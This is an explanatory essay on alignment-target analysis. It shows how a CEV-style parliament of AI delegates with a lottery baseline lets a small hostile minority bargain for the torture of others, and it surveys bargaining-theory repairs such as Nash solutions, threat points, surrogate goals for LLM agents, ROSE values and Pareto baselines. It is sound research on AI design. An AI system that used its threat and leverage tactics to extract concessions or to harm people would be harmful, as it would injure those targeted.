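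A small number of people, the fanatics, regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They aren't bargaining for anything. They believe that heretics deserve eternal torment, a view that Cederborg notes is a common one. (By a "tiny number" of fanatics Cederborg later explained that he had in mind something like one person in a hundred or a thousand.)

The fanatics most want a maximum punishment, in which a very capable AI makes each heretic's fate as horrible as it can. A lesser punishment is also possible, and is dreadful but much less so. Both the fanatics and the heretics prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one. The following numbers, for a population with 1% fanatics, fit both groups' preferences.

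| Outcome | Value to each heretic | Value to each fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −1,000 | 10 |
| Maximum punishment | −1,000,000 | 100 |
| Lottery: 99% none, 1% maximum | about −9,999 | 1 |

If talks fail, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, since even a 1% chance of it in the lottery is worth something to them. The heretics' delegates can prevent this only by offering something the fanatics like better, such as the lesser punishment. Both sides prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery, so nearly everyone votes for it and it wins.

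The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a quadrillion new minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then subjects each mind to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend for a quadrillion subjective years. The bargaining treats this as a minor concession. On a scale from the maximum punishment to no punishment, the lesser punishment in the table is 99.9% of the way to no punishment, so the heretics appear almost indifferent between it and being left alone.

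The deal also depends on how the fanatics value the two punishments. If their satisfaction rose in proportion to the heretics' suffering, the maximum punishment would be worth about 1,000 times as much to them as the lesser one, and they would keep their 1% chance of it rather than trade it for the lesser one. Someone whose utility is the exact opposite of everyone else's can't gain from a deal that benefits everyone else, so they would refuse to negotiate and would vote for the maximum punishment. Fanatics who are willing to settle for less are therefore more dangerous in this parliament than those who are not.

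The lottery never takes place, and the option with the most votes wins. If the talks had broken down, the maximum punishment would have received 1% of the votes and lost. The heretics suffer because their delegates made concessions to avoid a danger that did not exist. But counting votes protects the heretics only if enough voters agree on an alternative. If 80 million fanatics all voted for the same option and everyone else in a world of 8 billion voted for a personal utopia, the fanatics would win.

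### Five neighbours and one spoilant

The same thing can happen among the five neighbours at the reservoir. Suppose Bo sincerely wants the other four to suffer, the other four care only about themselves, and the AI can flood their land as well as divide the water.

| Outcome | Ada and Carl, each | Dina and Emil, each | Bo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the water evenly and harm nobody | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flood all four neighbours' fields | −1 | −1 | 4 |
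| Flood Dina's and Emil's houses; Ada and Carl give Bo their water | 0 | −10 | 7 |
| Flood all four neighbours' houses | −10 | −10 | 10 |

If there is no deal, four delegates vote for the even split and Bo's delegate votes to flood the houses. The four believe they face a 20% chance of losing their homes, so the gamble is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to each of them, while flooding the fields is worth −1. Bo values the gamble at 2 and flooded fields at 4. All five delegates therefore prefer flooding the fields to the gamble, and the motion passes unanimously. With one hostile person in five, the others would give up everything to avoid the gamble if h were above 4, and here it is 10.

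If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the four would vote for the even split and beat Bo four votes to one.

The bargain works only if promises are binding. A delegate who believes in the lottery would like to promise a vote for the fields and then vote for the even split, which would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Bo's delegate has a similar reason to cheat. If nobody can enforce the deal, everyone goes back to voting for their own favourite. A designer therefore can't prevent the bad compromises by making deals unenforceable without also losing the good ones that Newberry and Ord hoped for.

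### Why a ban on threats misses the problem

Bostrom's proposed rule against blackmail would stop some bargaining tactics, but Bo's delegate doesn't need them.

Suppose Carl only wants more water and has no wish to hurt anyone. His delegate could threaten that Carl will vote to flood everybody's houses unless he gets 60 units. If the others refuse, the delegate has no reason to follow through, because a vote to give Carl all 100 units would serve him better. The others' delegates know what Carl wants, so they can ignore the threat. A rule against blackmail would also forbid it, since its only purpose is to extract a concession.

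Bo's delegate can stay silent. Flooding the houses is Bo's first choice, so an honest delegate votes for it if there is no deal. The others recognize the danger without being told and make offers to avoid it. A rule against this vote would restrict what people may want from the AI, which goes much further than restricting how delegates negotiate.

Ordinary negotiators often can't tell a bluff from real malice, so a bluffer sometimes wins concessions and a hateful person sometimes isn't believed. Idealised delegates understand one another's preferences, so bluffing fails and hateful people get the full bargaining advantage of their hatred.

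### Buying safety at someone else's expense

The fanatics can offer different terms to different heretics. In a variant that Cederborg describes, half of the heretics are mild heretics, who would convert as part of a settlement, and half are severe heretics, who would not. The fanatics propose to spare the mild heretics who convert and to hurt the severe ones as much as possible within certain limits, such as limits on what kinds of new minds the AI may create and torture. Mild heretics have a reason to vote for this even if they bear the severe heretics no ill will, because it is the only sure way to keep the AI from using its ingenuity to hurt them or future people they care about.

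If fanatics make up 1% of the population and the other two groups 49.5% each, the deal gets 50.5% of the votes, because the fanatics have frightened one of the two groups they want to harm into voting with them.

The five neighbours can reach the same result. Bo's delegate offers to spare Ada and Carl if they hand over their water and vote to flood Dina's and Emil's houses. The table shows what each neighbour expects under each set of votes, given that the delegates believe in the lottery.

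| How the delegates vote | Ada and Carl expect | Dina and Emil expect | Bo expects | What wins when the AI counts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: 4 for the even split, 1 for flooding all the houses | −1.2 | −1.2 | 2 | The even split |
| All 5 for flooding the fields | −1 | −1 | 4 | Flooding all four neighbours' fields |
| 3 for flooding Dina's and Emil's houses, 2 for the even split | 0.4 | −5.6 | 4.2 | Flooding Dina's and Emil's houses |

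By this calculation, Ada, Bo and Carl all do better than they would by flooding everyone's fields, so their delegates have reason to form a coalition against Dina's and Emil's. Dina's and Emil's delegates may still try to improve the terms. They expect −5.6 if they hold out, so they would vote for a punishment of their own people that they valued at −5, and the final vote might again be unanimous.

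This resembles a minimum winning coalition, except that Ada and Carl give up their water instead of receiving a share of the surplus. In return, they get relief from a danger that Bo's own preferences created. Who gets left out may also be more predictable than in a coalition that only divides money. The severe heretics are a fixed group because they won't do what the fanatics require, whereas the neighbours are interchangeable.

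Concern for others can break up this coalition. If Ada valued the welfare of each of the other three victims at more than about 18% of her own, her delegate would prefer flooding everybody's fields to flooding Dina's and Emil's houses. But this concern would only spread the damage among the victims. The danger would end entirely only if all four stopped believing that Bo might win the draw.

### Are the stakes too extreme to take seriously?

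Critics have compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a passer-by's wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. The passer-by could justify refusing by holding that utilities are bounded, so that past some point a worse outcome hardly lowers a person's utility further. If human preferences are like this, the critics argue, heretics would consider the lesser and maximum punishments almost equally bad and wouldn't accept the lesser one to avoid a risk of the maximum.

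Cederborg answers that Pascal's mugging usually concerns probabilities far smaller than one in a hundred or one in a thousand. This part of the reply seems right, since people sensibly insure their houses against less likely disasters. He also concedes that the heretics would refuse the lesser punishment if it were already close to the worst thing on their scale. But he expects a very capable AI to find something far worse, because the lesser punishment is limited to what a heretic can comprehend and the maximum punishment is not.

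The second part of the reply is weaker. A bounded utility scale limits the loss the others will accept. If the lowest possible utility is −H, they will never concede more than p(1 + H). They will also refuse any punishment that they consider more than p times as bad as the maximum one. With 1% fanatics, the lesser punishment must be no more than a hundredth as bad as the worst possible outcome, by the heretics' own estimate. If they consider a year of torture half as bad as an eternity of it, they will refuse the year.

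A bound therefore helps a great deal, but it has to be tight. Even if nothing could be more than 50 times as bad as the best future is good, a hostile 1% could still take about half of everything. H has to be below 99 to keep the 1% from taking all of it.

Another critic doubts the negative skew. Evolution may have made the worst suffering much more intense than the greatest happiness, but minds designed for well-being might feel both about equally. With h = 1, a hostile 1% could obtain at most 2% of the total, and spoilants could take everything only if they made up at least half of the population. This is a good reason to hope the problem would be smaller among future minds, but it is less reassuring for the people the delegates represent at the time of the vote, unless extrapolation also changes how those people weigh suffering.

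The same critic thinks true fanatics are too rare for their votes to count for much. But their leverage shrinks only in proportion to their numbers. If spoilants are ten times rarer, h has to be roughly ten times larger before the others will give up everything, and a very capable AI might be able to make h that large.

### Would hatred survive reflection?

CEV doesn't act on people's present wishes, and many cruel wishes may rest on mistakes. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. One critic of Cederborg guesses that no human would still favour eternal torture after proper reflection, and another suggests that the concept of heresy might become meaningless once everybody knew the truth about the universe.

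Cederborg agrees that reflection would change some people but thinks it is unlikely to change all of them. Someone who wants heretics punished because they believe heretics will harm others can learn otherwise, but someone who values the punishment itself has made no factual error for the AI to correct. Such a view can be built from common beliefs, such as that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that anyone who fails in a duty to punish them is also in the wrong. Suppose that 1% of people are hostile now and that extrapolation removes the hostility in 999 out of every 1,000 of them. One person in 100,000 would remain a spoilant, and the threshold would rise from 99 to 99,999. That is a large improvement if h has a limit, but it doesn't help if h is unlimited.

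Extrapolation might even bring out hostility that people don't yet know they have. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff believes he does too, but his actual goal is for other people to have the right morals, and he assumes they would if they knew about factory farming. When Jeff learns that most people would go on eating meat after hearing all the facts and reflecting on them, he concludes that they are bad and deserve punishment. In a political argument, nobody can tell the two men apart, and it is usually fair to treat everyone as a Todd, but in the parliament a single Jeff could have more influence than a large number of Todds.

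This undercuts the original appeal of combining CEV with a parliament. Yudkowsky had hoped that a small group with strong feelings about animals could protect them. Todd's delegate can bargain for that, but the other delegates will concede only as much as they would lose under Todd's first choice. If an AI could supply meat without killing anything, they would lose very little, so Todd's delegate could not get much from them. They would lose far more under Jeff's first choice, so they would concede more to avoid it.

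Nobody has extrapolated what a person would want after idealized reflection, so neither side has direct evidence. Relying on reflection to remove the problem would depend on a prediction about billions of people, and a handful of exceptions might be enough to make it fail.

### Why moral theories rarely behave like this

*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, a follow-up to Cederborg's argument, stresses that the flaw went unnoticed for many years. Yudkowsky's page had applied the parliament to people by 2016, seven years before Cederborg described the flaw.

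One reason may be that the procedure looks safe in the setting Bostrom designed it for. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* observes that it would be very surprising if a person gave some credence to a moral theory that calls for hurting another theory they also find plausible. Such a theory is possible, and if it existed, it would dominate Bostrom's parliament too. But among billions of people, some almost certainly want to hurt others.

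The range of options also differs. Yudkowsky's definition of a spoilant includes agents whose goals merely happen to be terrible by others' standards, so a theory can be one by accident. For instance, a person might put 1% credence in a religion that demands the torment of unbelievers and the rest in utilitarianism. If that person is deciding what to have for dinner, none of the options would torment unbelievers, so the utilitarian delegates have little to fear. They would have much more to fear if the parliament were choosing goals for a very powerful AI.

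Newberry and Ord consider a danger they call fanaticism, in which a theory that someone barely believes takes over their decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. One of their examples is a theory on which killing the smallest insect is as bad as killing a human being. If a person simply multiplies credence by stakes, that theory may outweigh all the others. Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament resists this because a theory's influence depends on its number of delegates, and doesn't grow just because more decisions are momentous under that theory.

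The formula for what the others will concede, pD, doesn't include how much the group cares about its own first choice, so a theory can't gain power in the parliament by assigning huge stakes to everything. But the formula does include how much the others care about avoiding that choice, so a theory can gain power if its first choice is something everybody else cares enormously about avoiding.

Yudkowsky fully conceded the point, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also said that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't have tried to implement it anyway. He didn't say in his note what baseline should replace the lottery.

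### What happens without the lottery

The simplest repair is to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes wins. Bo then has no leverage over the other four neighbours, and the 1% of fanatics have none over the heretics. However, as *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* acknowledges, this also restores the power of a solid majority, such as the 51% who would mildly like to hurt everyone else.

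Cederborg claims that under the lottery the same majority would back down at once. Suppose that each side values its own plan for the world at 1 and the other side's plan at 0, and that both value a compromise at 0.8. If the majority's plan also includes torturing the minority, each member of the majority values it 0.001 more and each member of the minority values it a million less. Without a deal, the majority's members expect 0.51 × 1.001, or about 0.51. The compromise gives them 0.8, so they have good reason to give up the torture.

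But the lottery also leaves room for deals other than the compromise. Each member of the minority expects a 51% chance of losing a million units, so they would also accept the majority's whole plan without the torture, a deal that gives the majority 1 and the minority 0. They would even accept a milder punishment. The majority would then gain the same kind of advantage from its faint dislike that the fanatics get from their hatred. The lottery therefore protects this minority from the worst outcome but not from losing everything else.

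A designer could try to compromise by leaving small groups out of the lottery. If the delegates believed that ballots with less than 5% support had no chance of winning, a hostile 1% would lose its leverage, but so would a harmless 1% that hoped for a sanctuary. A hostile group of 5% would keep its leverage, and it could take everything once h passed 19.

Adding up everyone's utilities avoids both the lottery and the vote, but it can give control to another kind of unusual person. To compare people fairly, the AI might rescale each person's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible options. Suppose there are 100 options, and Bo cares about only one and considers the rest equally worthless. Rescaling puts his favourite about 10 units above the others. If each of the other four neighbours finds half of the options good and half bad, the gap between good and bad is only 2 units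 for each neighbour. Bo's favourite then wins even if all four consider it bad, because his 10 units outweigh their combined 8. With billions of people, Bo would need a much longer list of options, but there could easily be enough possible designs for a successor AI. Cederborg uses a person like this to show that such an AI would obey Bo whatever he wanted, even if everyone else considered it the worst possible outcome.

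According to Cederborg, all these failures occur because Emil has no meaningful say in which of other people's wishes about him the AI adopts, whether the others decide by a lottery, a majority or a sum. Cederborg's proposed repair would give him that say.

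## What delegates get if talks fail: disagreement points and threats

Yudkowsky gave up the lottery baseline without naming a replacement. Delegates still need a baseline to bargain, because they compare each offer with the disagreement point, which is what everyone gets if talks fail. When a deal needs everyone's consent, a bad fallback can ruin Emil and a good one helps him. Under majority rule, however, a good fallback could get him left out of the coalition.

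### Multiplying the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from a chance to cooperate. His answer, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, is the available outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where uᵢ is person i's utility from the deal and dᵢ is their utility at the disagreement point. Only deals that leave both people at or above their fallbacks count. With more people, the same rule multiplies everybody's gains together.

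Nash derived the formula from a few axioms. No available outcome may be better for both people than the chosen deal. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen must not change which deal they choose, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying one person's utilities by ten must not change the deal.

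We can prove this by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product gives each of the two people a gain of 1. No available deal can give them more than 2 in total, because some lottery between that deal and the first one would then have a larger product. The available deals therefore all fit inside a symmetrical set containing every deal whose gains add up to at most 2. The axioms require a gain of 1 each in that larger set, and they also require the outcome to stay the same when the extra deals are removed.

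In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his. Nobody has to decide whether Bill's gain is larger than Jack's, as they would if they were adding up utilities.

This solution treats minorities much better than majority bargaining does. If Dina and Emil gain nothing, the product is zero, so any deal in which all five neighbours gain has a higher product. However, the solution guarantees people only their fallback, and they may get no more than that if no deal improves on the fallback for everyone.

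Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain while the others stay at their fallbacks. Suppose Ada and Emil divide 100 units of water, both would otherwise get none, and Emil has no use for more than 50. Nash's formula gives them 50 units each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ada 66.7 and Emil 33.3, two thirds of the most each could gain. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) notes that this solution replaces the independence axiom with monotonicity, which says roughly that a person must not lose when the range of deals expands in their favour. When everyone values each unit equally and can use all of the water, the two solutions agree, so switching between them would not help anyone in the next example.

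### What a bad fallback costs

Suppose three people divide a surplus of 1, and each person's utility equals their share. If nobody gets anything without a deal, each ends up with 1/3. Now suppose the third person's fallback drops to −0.6, perhaps because the AI would damage their property if talks failed. The three gain 1.6 in total by agreeing, or about 0.53 each. The other two end up with 0.53 each, while the third person ends up with −0.6 + 0.53, or about −0.07, which means they get none of the surplus and give up a little of what they already owned.

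With n people whose fallbacks add up to D, each person gets

uᵢ = dᵢ + (1 − D) / n.

| Third person's fallback | Third person gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.6 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| −3 | −1.67 | 1.33 |
| −30 | −19.67 | 10.33 |

In a bargain among n people, lowering one person's fallback by 1 lowers that person's payoff by (n − 1)/n. With three people, the payoff falls by 2/3. With 8 billion, it falls by almost 1, and each of the others gains about one eight-billionth. If the fallback can be arbitrarily bad, the loss can be arbitrarily large, even though the victim's own delegate agrees to every deal.

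The rules can still limit how much anyone loses. If the delegates may divide only the surplus and not what people already own, the third person cannot go below zero. With a fallback of −0.6, that person would get nothing and the other two would each get half of the surplus.

Nash's 1950 model avoided the worst of this by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so either could refuse a deal without being harmed by the other. That assumption fails if an AI can flood Emil's house while the talks are deadlocked.

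### Threats that the parties choose

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. Each party first commits to a threat that it will carry out if talks fail. Both then state their demands. If the demands are incompatible, both carry out their threats, so the threats determine the disagreement point.

If Ada and Emil are dividing 100 units, Ada gets

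50 + (her fallback − Emil's fallback) / 2,

so she benefits from any threat that would hurt Emil more than it would hurt her. Suppose she can wreck his pumps at a cost of 10 units to herself and 70 to him, and he has no threat of his own. Their fallbacks are −10 and −70, so Ada gets 80 and Emil gets 20. If she finds a way to do 170 units of damage at the same cost, she gets 130 and Emil pays her 30. She never has to touch the pumps.

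With more than two people, coalitions threaten each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post about alternatives to such rules, explains that for every possible split of the players into two camps, each camp tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. People therefore have a reason to plan to harm others even if they feel no ill will towards them.

An AI parliament can remove this incentive by fixing the fallback in advance, so that nothing a delegate says or promises can change it. But people could still try to change their own preferences before the AI reads them. If someone managed to train themselves to want a terrible outcome, they would sincerely want it rather than be bluffing, and their delegate would bargain accordingly.

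Another suggestion is to make delegates insensitive to anything worse than the fallback, so that extreme threats cannot sway them. But then, if Emil is already at his fallback, his delegate has no reason to vote against torturing him.

### Making threats less harmful

Some researchers leave the threats in place and try to reduce the damage when bargaining goes wrong. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives two main examples.

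One defense against threats is a surrogate goal. Suppose Ada threatens to wreck Emil's field unless his AI agent hands over his water. Emil gives the agent a new goal of protecting a worthless scarecrow, and makes it care slightly more about the scarecrow than the field. Ada now does better to threaten the scarecrow. The agent concedes as much as before, but if talks fail, Emil loses a scarecrow instead of his crops. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops ways to make language-model agents respond equally to both kinds of threat, and stresses that the other side must believe the agent has the new goal.

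The Center's other example is a simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that can condition their decisions on each other's programs and renegotiate when their demands clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, agents with suitable beliefs will each get at least roughly what they would get by conceding everything to the other side. Without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee itself more. If Ada and Emil both insist on 60 units and would otherwise break the dam in a fight, renegotiation saves the dam. But Emil is still guaranteed nothing if Ada insists on all 100.

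Safe Pareto improvements are therefore not meant to protect a weak party from a strong one. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees an advantage in the fact that its main examples leave each party's demands, and so its bargaining power, unchanged. Higher demands could clash and make conflict more likely, while lower ones would make a party easier to exploit. The Center also warns that an agent who expects conflict to do less damage might raise its demands, and that parties might insist on different safe improvements and end up bargaining over which to use.

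None of this works on someone who wants the harm itself. Ada can accept a burnt scarecrow because she only wanted water. Bo wants to see Emil's field ruined and would gain nothing from burning the scarecrow or winning a simulated war, so his delegate would still prefer ruining the real field.

### Paying for what the threatener gives up

A later post in the same LessWrong series proposed the ROSE value, which changes how much a threat is worth. Suppose Ada has an action that would gain her 10 units and make Emil lose 100. Under the threat-based rule, she gets 55 for not taking it, or 505 if Emil would lose 1,000. The ROSE value averages over which player has the initiative and ties what Ada gets to what she would gain from the action, so she would get about 10 in both cases. A button that destroyed Emil's property but gave her nothing would not improve her position.

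This would also reduce the reward for sincere hostility, but not remove it. If Bo would give up 10 units of water to see Emil's field flooded, the rule counts the flood as an opportunity worth 10 units to Bo, and the others give him roughly that much to forgo it. His leverage depends on how much he would enjoy the flood, rather than on how much his victims would suffer, as it did under the lottery baseline. This is a tighter limit unless someone would give up everything they own to hurt others, as a fanatic would.

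The ROSE value is unfinished. It is hard to distinguish a threat to do damage unless paid from an ordinary offer to do something useful in return for payment. An early version for three or more players could leave a player with less than they could have secured alone, though a revised version corrected this. The calculation is simplest when people can pay each other in something like money, but there may be no equivalent of money when the choice is between ways of life.

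### Choosing where negotiation starts

A designer who sets the fallback decides much of the result. Suppose the five neighbours now draw 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units of water, and the AI can double the total supply to 200. Each neighbour values every unit equally, and they can pay each other in property worth a known amount of water. The table applies Nash's formula to four fallbacks.

| If talks fail | Ada | Bo | Carl | Dina | Emil |
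|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their present draw | 60 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| The AI does nothing; the gates stay shut and Emil loses 50 units' worth of land to flooding | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone gets an equal share of the present 100 units | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone gets no water and loses all their property, worth 500, 300, 200, 100 and 50 units | −230 | −30 | 70 | 170 | 220 |

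Using the present world as the disagreement point protects what people already have. It gives the least to those who have little, including people who have little because they were robbed. It is also ambiguous, because the world would keep changing even if nobody built the AI, so a designer has to choose between today's holdings and a forecast of what would happen to them.

Inaction is not necessarily a neutral disagreement point, because its effects depend on what the AI already controls. If the AI runs the sluice gates, doing nothing can flood a field. Using "no AI at all" avoids that problem, but many people may expect terrible things without a powerful AI, such as deaths from diseases it could have cured. People who don't mind those things would then be in a strong bargaining position.

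How strong follows from Nash's product. Suppose 99 people out of 100 share a plan worth 1 to each of them. The hundredth person has another plan, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else. The fallback is worth −F to the 99. The hundredth person values both the fallback and the majority's plan at 0. If the delegates can agree on a lottery between the two plans, the product of the gains is largest when the hundredth person's plan has a probability of

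(1 + F) / 100.

That is 1% when F is 0, 50% when F is 49, and 100% when F is 99. The same threshold applied to a hostile 1% under the lottery baseline, but here the hundredth person doesn't have to be hostile, as long as they don't mind what everyone else dreads.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found this more generally when moral theories bargain in place of people. They raised each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory. A theory with 1% credence can prevail if the fallback is far worse by its rival's standards but only slightly worse by its own. They considered three fallbacks: a lottery among the theories' favourite options, each theory's worst outcome, and an outside standard such as doing nothing. They concluded that no choice was uniquely compelling.

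An equal division has the advantage that it doesn't depend on present wealth or people's fears. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a similar starting point for moral uncertainty, in which each theory receives resources in proportion to one's credence in it. A critic objected that a method for handling moral uncertainty should work out the right division of resources, not assume it. For people, an equal share is at least a familiar standard of fairness.

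But an equal share doesn't protect anyone unless there are limits on how people may use it. Yudkowsky's calculation assumed that a hostile person can do 100 times as much damage as a friendly person can do good with the same resources. If 1% of people hold 1% of the resources and spend them on hurting the rest, the damage can cancel the good done with the other 99%, just as it did when they had a 1% chance of controlling everything.

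The worst-outcome fallback gives the strangest results, because people do better the less they fear the worst case. Ada starts with the most, so she has the most to lose and ends up giving up 230 units.

This fallback also lets whoever writes the list of options influence the deal. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah administers grants and is torn between a theory on which animals have moral status and one on which they don't. Cash transfers score 10 on both theories, a leaflet campaign for veganism scores 20 on the first and 0 on the second, and fighting a disease scores 15 and 9. With each theory's worst score as its fallback, fighting the disease has the highest product of gains. Suppose someone then applies for a grant to inject huge numbers of rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. Nobody would fund this, but it lowers the first theory's fallback enough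 that cash transfers win instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only options that no other option beats on every theory.

The outcome also depends on whether the delegates bargain over decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example of two moral theories that disagree about two decisions, where the stakes are much higher for one theory in the first decision and for the other theory in the second. If the theories' delegates bargain over each decision separately, the result is two coin flips, worth 0 on average to both. If they bargain over both together, each gets its way on the decision that matters most to its theory, which is worth 9 to both on a scale that runs up to 10. A minority with one overriding concern therefore has a reason to prefer a single broad negotiation, if its fallback is tolerable.

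A designer must also decide whether the fallback should include what some people could achieve without the rest. Suppose Ada, Bo and Carl divide 100 units, and Ada and Bo could build a smaller dam that gave them 25 units each. If those 25 units count as their fallbacks, Ada and Bo get 41.7 each and Carl gets 16.7. Ray and Vohra (2024) show that a set of axioms close to Nash's leads to a different treatment, in which what a coalition could achieve alone constrains the deal but is not subtracted from the payoffs. An even split gives Ada and Bo more than the smaller dam would, so Carl gets 33.3 units.

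### Allowing only changes that hurt nobody

A designer could also forbid delegates from voting for anything that would leave a person worse off than some baseline. The AI researcher davidad proposed a version of this in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). He argues that plans for using powerful AI should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", and suggests a Nash bargaining solution that starts from the random-dictator baseline. In a later exchange with Cederborg, he explained that the random dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. A fanatic who won the draw could not have heretics tortured, because torture would leave them worse off than they would be in that world.

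Cederborg replies in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that with billions of people the delegates would have nothing to vote on, because any action by a powerful AI, including inaction, would make things worse for somebody. For example, a fanatic may believe that an AI able to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and may prefer a world without AI to one run by an AI that neglects this duty. Whatever satisfies the fanatic is unacceptable to the heretics, so one such fanatic and one heretic are enough to rule out every option.

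A critic answered that people can usually get an opponent to agree by compensating him. Suppose an AI can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who resents each cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. The AI can give each heretic one cake and the fanatic 11. The fanatic still gains the equivalent of two cakes, so everyone is better off, though the division is unfair.

This answer works only if there are few such people or their resentment is weak. Suppose a spiteful person needs s extra cakes to make up for each cake that goes to someone else. Then that person must receive at least s/(1 + s) of all the cakes, and the AI can satisfy at most

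1 + 1/s

spiteful people. With s = 1, each needs half of everything, so two of them take it all and a third makes agreement impossible. With s = 0.01, the limit is 101 people. If one person in a thousand were spiteful, there would be 8 million of them, and s would have to be below about one in 8 million. The critic hoped that the resources of a whole universe would leave room for a deal, but the number of cakes doesn't appear in the formula. More resources would help only if people stopped resenting others' gains beyond some point, or resented only a few others.

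Hostility of some kind is not rare. In a survey the critic cited, over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people would want after careful reflection. Many of these people would probably accept a bribe, but Cederborg's argument requires only a few who would refuse any bribe.

The critic came to accept that the argument holds when the baseline is a world with no AI, but proposed a different baseline, in which the AI already exists and does nothing. Nobody could then object to a plan merely because it involved having an AI. Cederborg answered that some fanatics would not think a permanently idle machine was in charge of anything, and would start to object once it acted. The new baseline still has the clear advantage that inaction is always allowed, because it leaves everyone exactly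 at the baseline. If the delegates can agree on nothing else, the AI stays idle and its benefits are lost, but it doesn't torture anyone.

Another possible answer is to ignore spiteful preferences when deciding who is worse off. Economists implicitly do this when they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement, since somebody presumably wants the beneficiaries to suffer. Cederborg points out, however, that people can make incompatible demands without spite. For example, two people with different ideals may each find it intolerable for an AI that doesn't share their ideals to control the world.

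davidad's phrase "as close as possible" suggests a looser standard, under which a plan could go ahead over a few objections. That would rescue the proposal from the empty list, but somebody would then have to decide which objections to override, and the person overridden could be the heretic and not the fanatic. Leaving the most stubborn people out of the calculation has a similar drawback. Cederborg expects the remaining negotiations to favour those who are only just willing to accept a bribe, and their price may be control over how other people live.

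Cederborg's argument is convincing if a person counts as worse off whenever the world contains something they strongly object to. It is much weaker if only changes to their own life count, because an AI could easily give all five neighbours more water without taking anything from any of them.

### Adding up rescaled utilities

Maximising a sum of utilities requires no fallback, so nobody can gain by making the fallback worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for moral uncertainty, bargaining is inferior to at least one such method. That method rescales the theories' scores so that they all vary equally, for example by normalising their variance, and picks the option with the highest credence-weighted total.

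The rat experiments are a problem for variance normalisation too. If Abdullah gives both theories equal credence, fighting the disease wins when there are three applications. Adding the rat experiments greatly increases the variance in scores under the theory on which animals count, so normalising shrinks that theory's preferences among the other three applications, and the cash transfers win. An agenda setter could therefore change the result by adding an option that nobody wants.

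People with unusual preferences pose a greater danger, as when Bo cared about only one of 100 options and outweighed his four neighbours. With N options, rescaling puts his favourite above the rest by

N / √(N − 1),

or roughly the square root of N. With four options his lead is only 2.3, which is why the problem hardly shows when one person weighs a few possible actions.

Bo needs a lead of about 16 billion to overrule 8 billion people who all consider his favourite bad and who each have a gap of 2 units between good and bad options. That lead requires about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows how a choice of successor AI could easily exceed that number. If each person's delegate can get anywhere from zero to 10²⁰ votes, varying the votes of just two delegates already gives about 10⁴⁰ designs.

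Bo's inflexibility gives him an advantage that ordinary people lack, because they like many outcomes almost as much as their favourite. Someone who wants a world full of pleasant lives, for example, would be almost as happy with countless slightly different versions of those lives.

An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other option would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Counting only these options would deal with Abdullah's rats, but it would probably not stop Bo. His favourite is always on the frontier, since any other option would make him worse off, and when billions of people disagree, a vast number of other options are likely to be on it too.

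Rescaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 would stop him, because no one person could then outweigh two others who cared just as much. It would also restrain Cederborg's 51% majority if torturing the minority mattered only slightly to its members and enormously to the victims. But the rescaling also limits how much a victim's suffering can count. If Bo and Carl want most to hurt Emil, and Ada and Dina don't care, the total is 2 for hurting him and 1 for sparing him, however badly Bo and Carl want to hurt him.

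## Higher quotas, vetoes and vote budgets as protection

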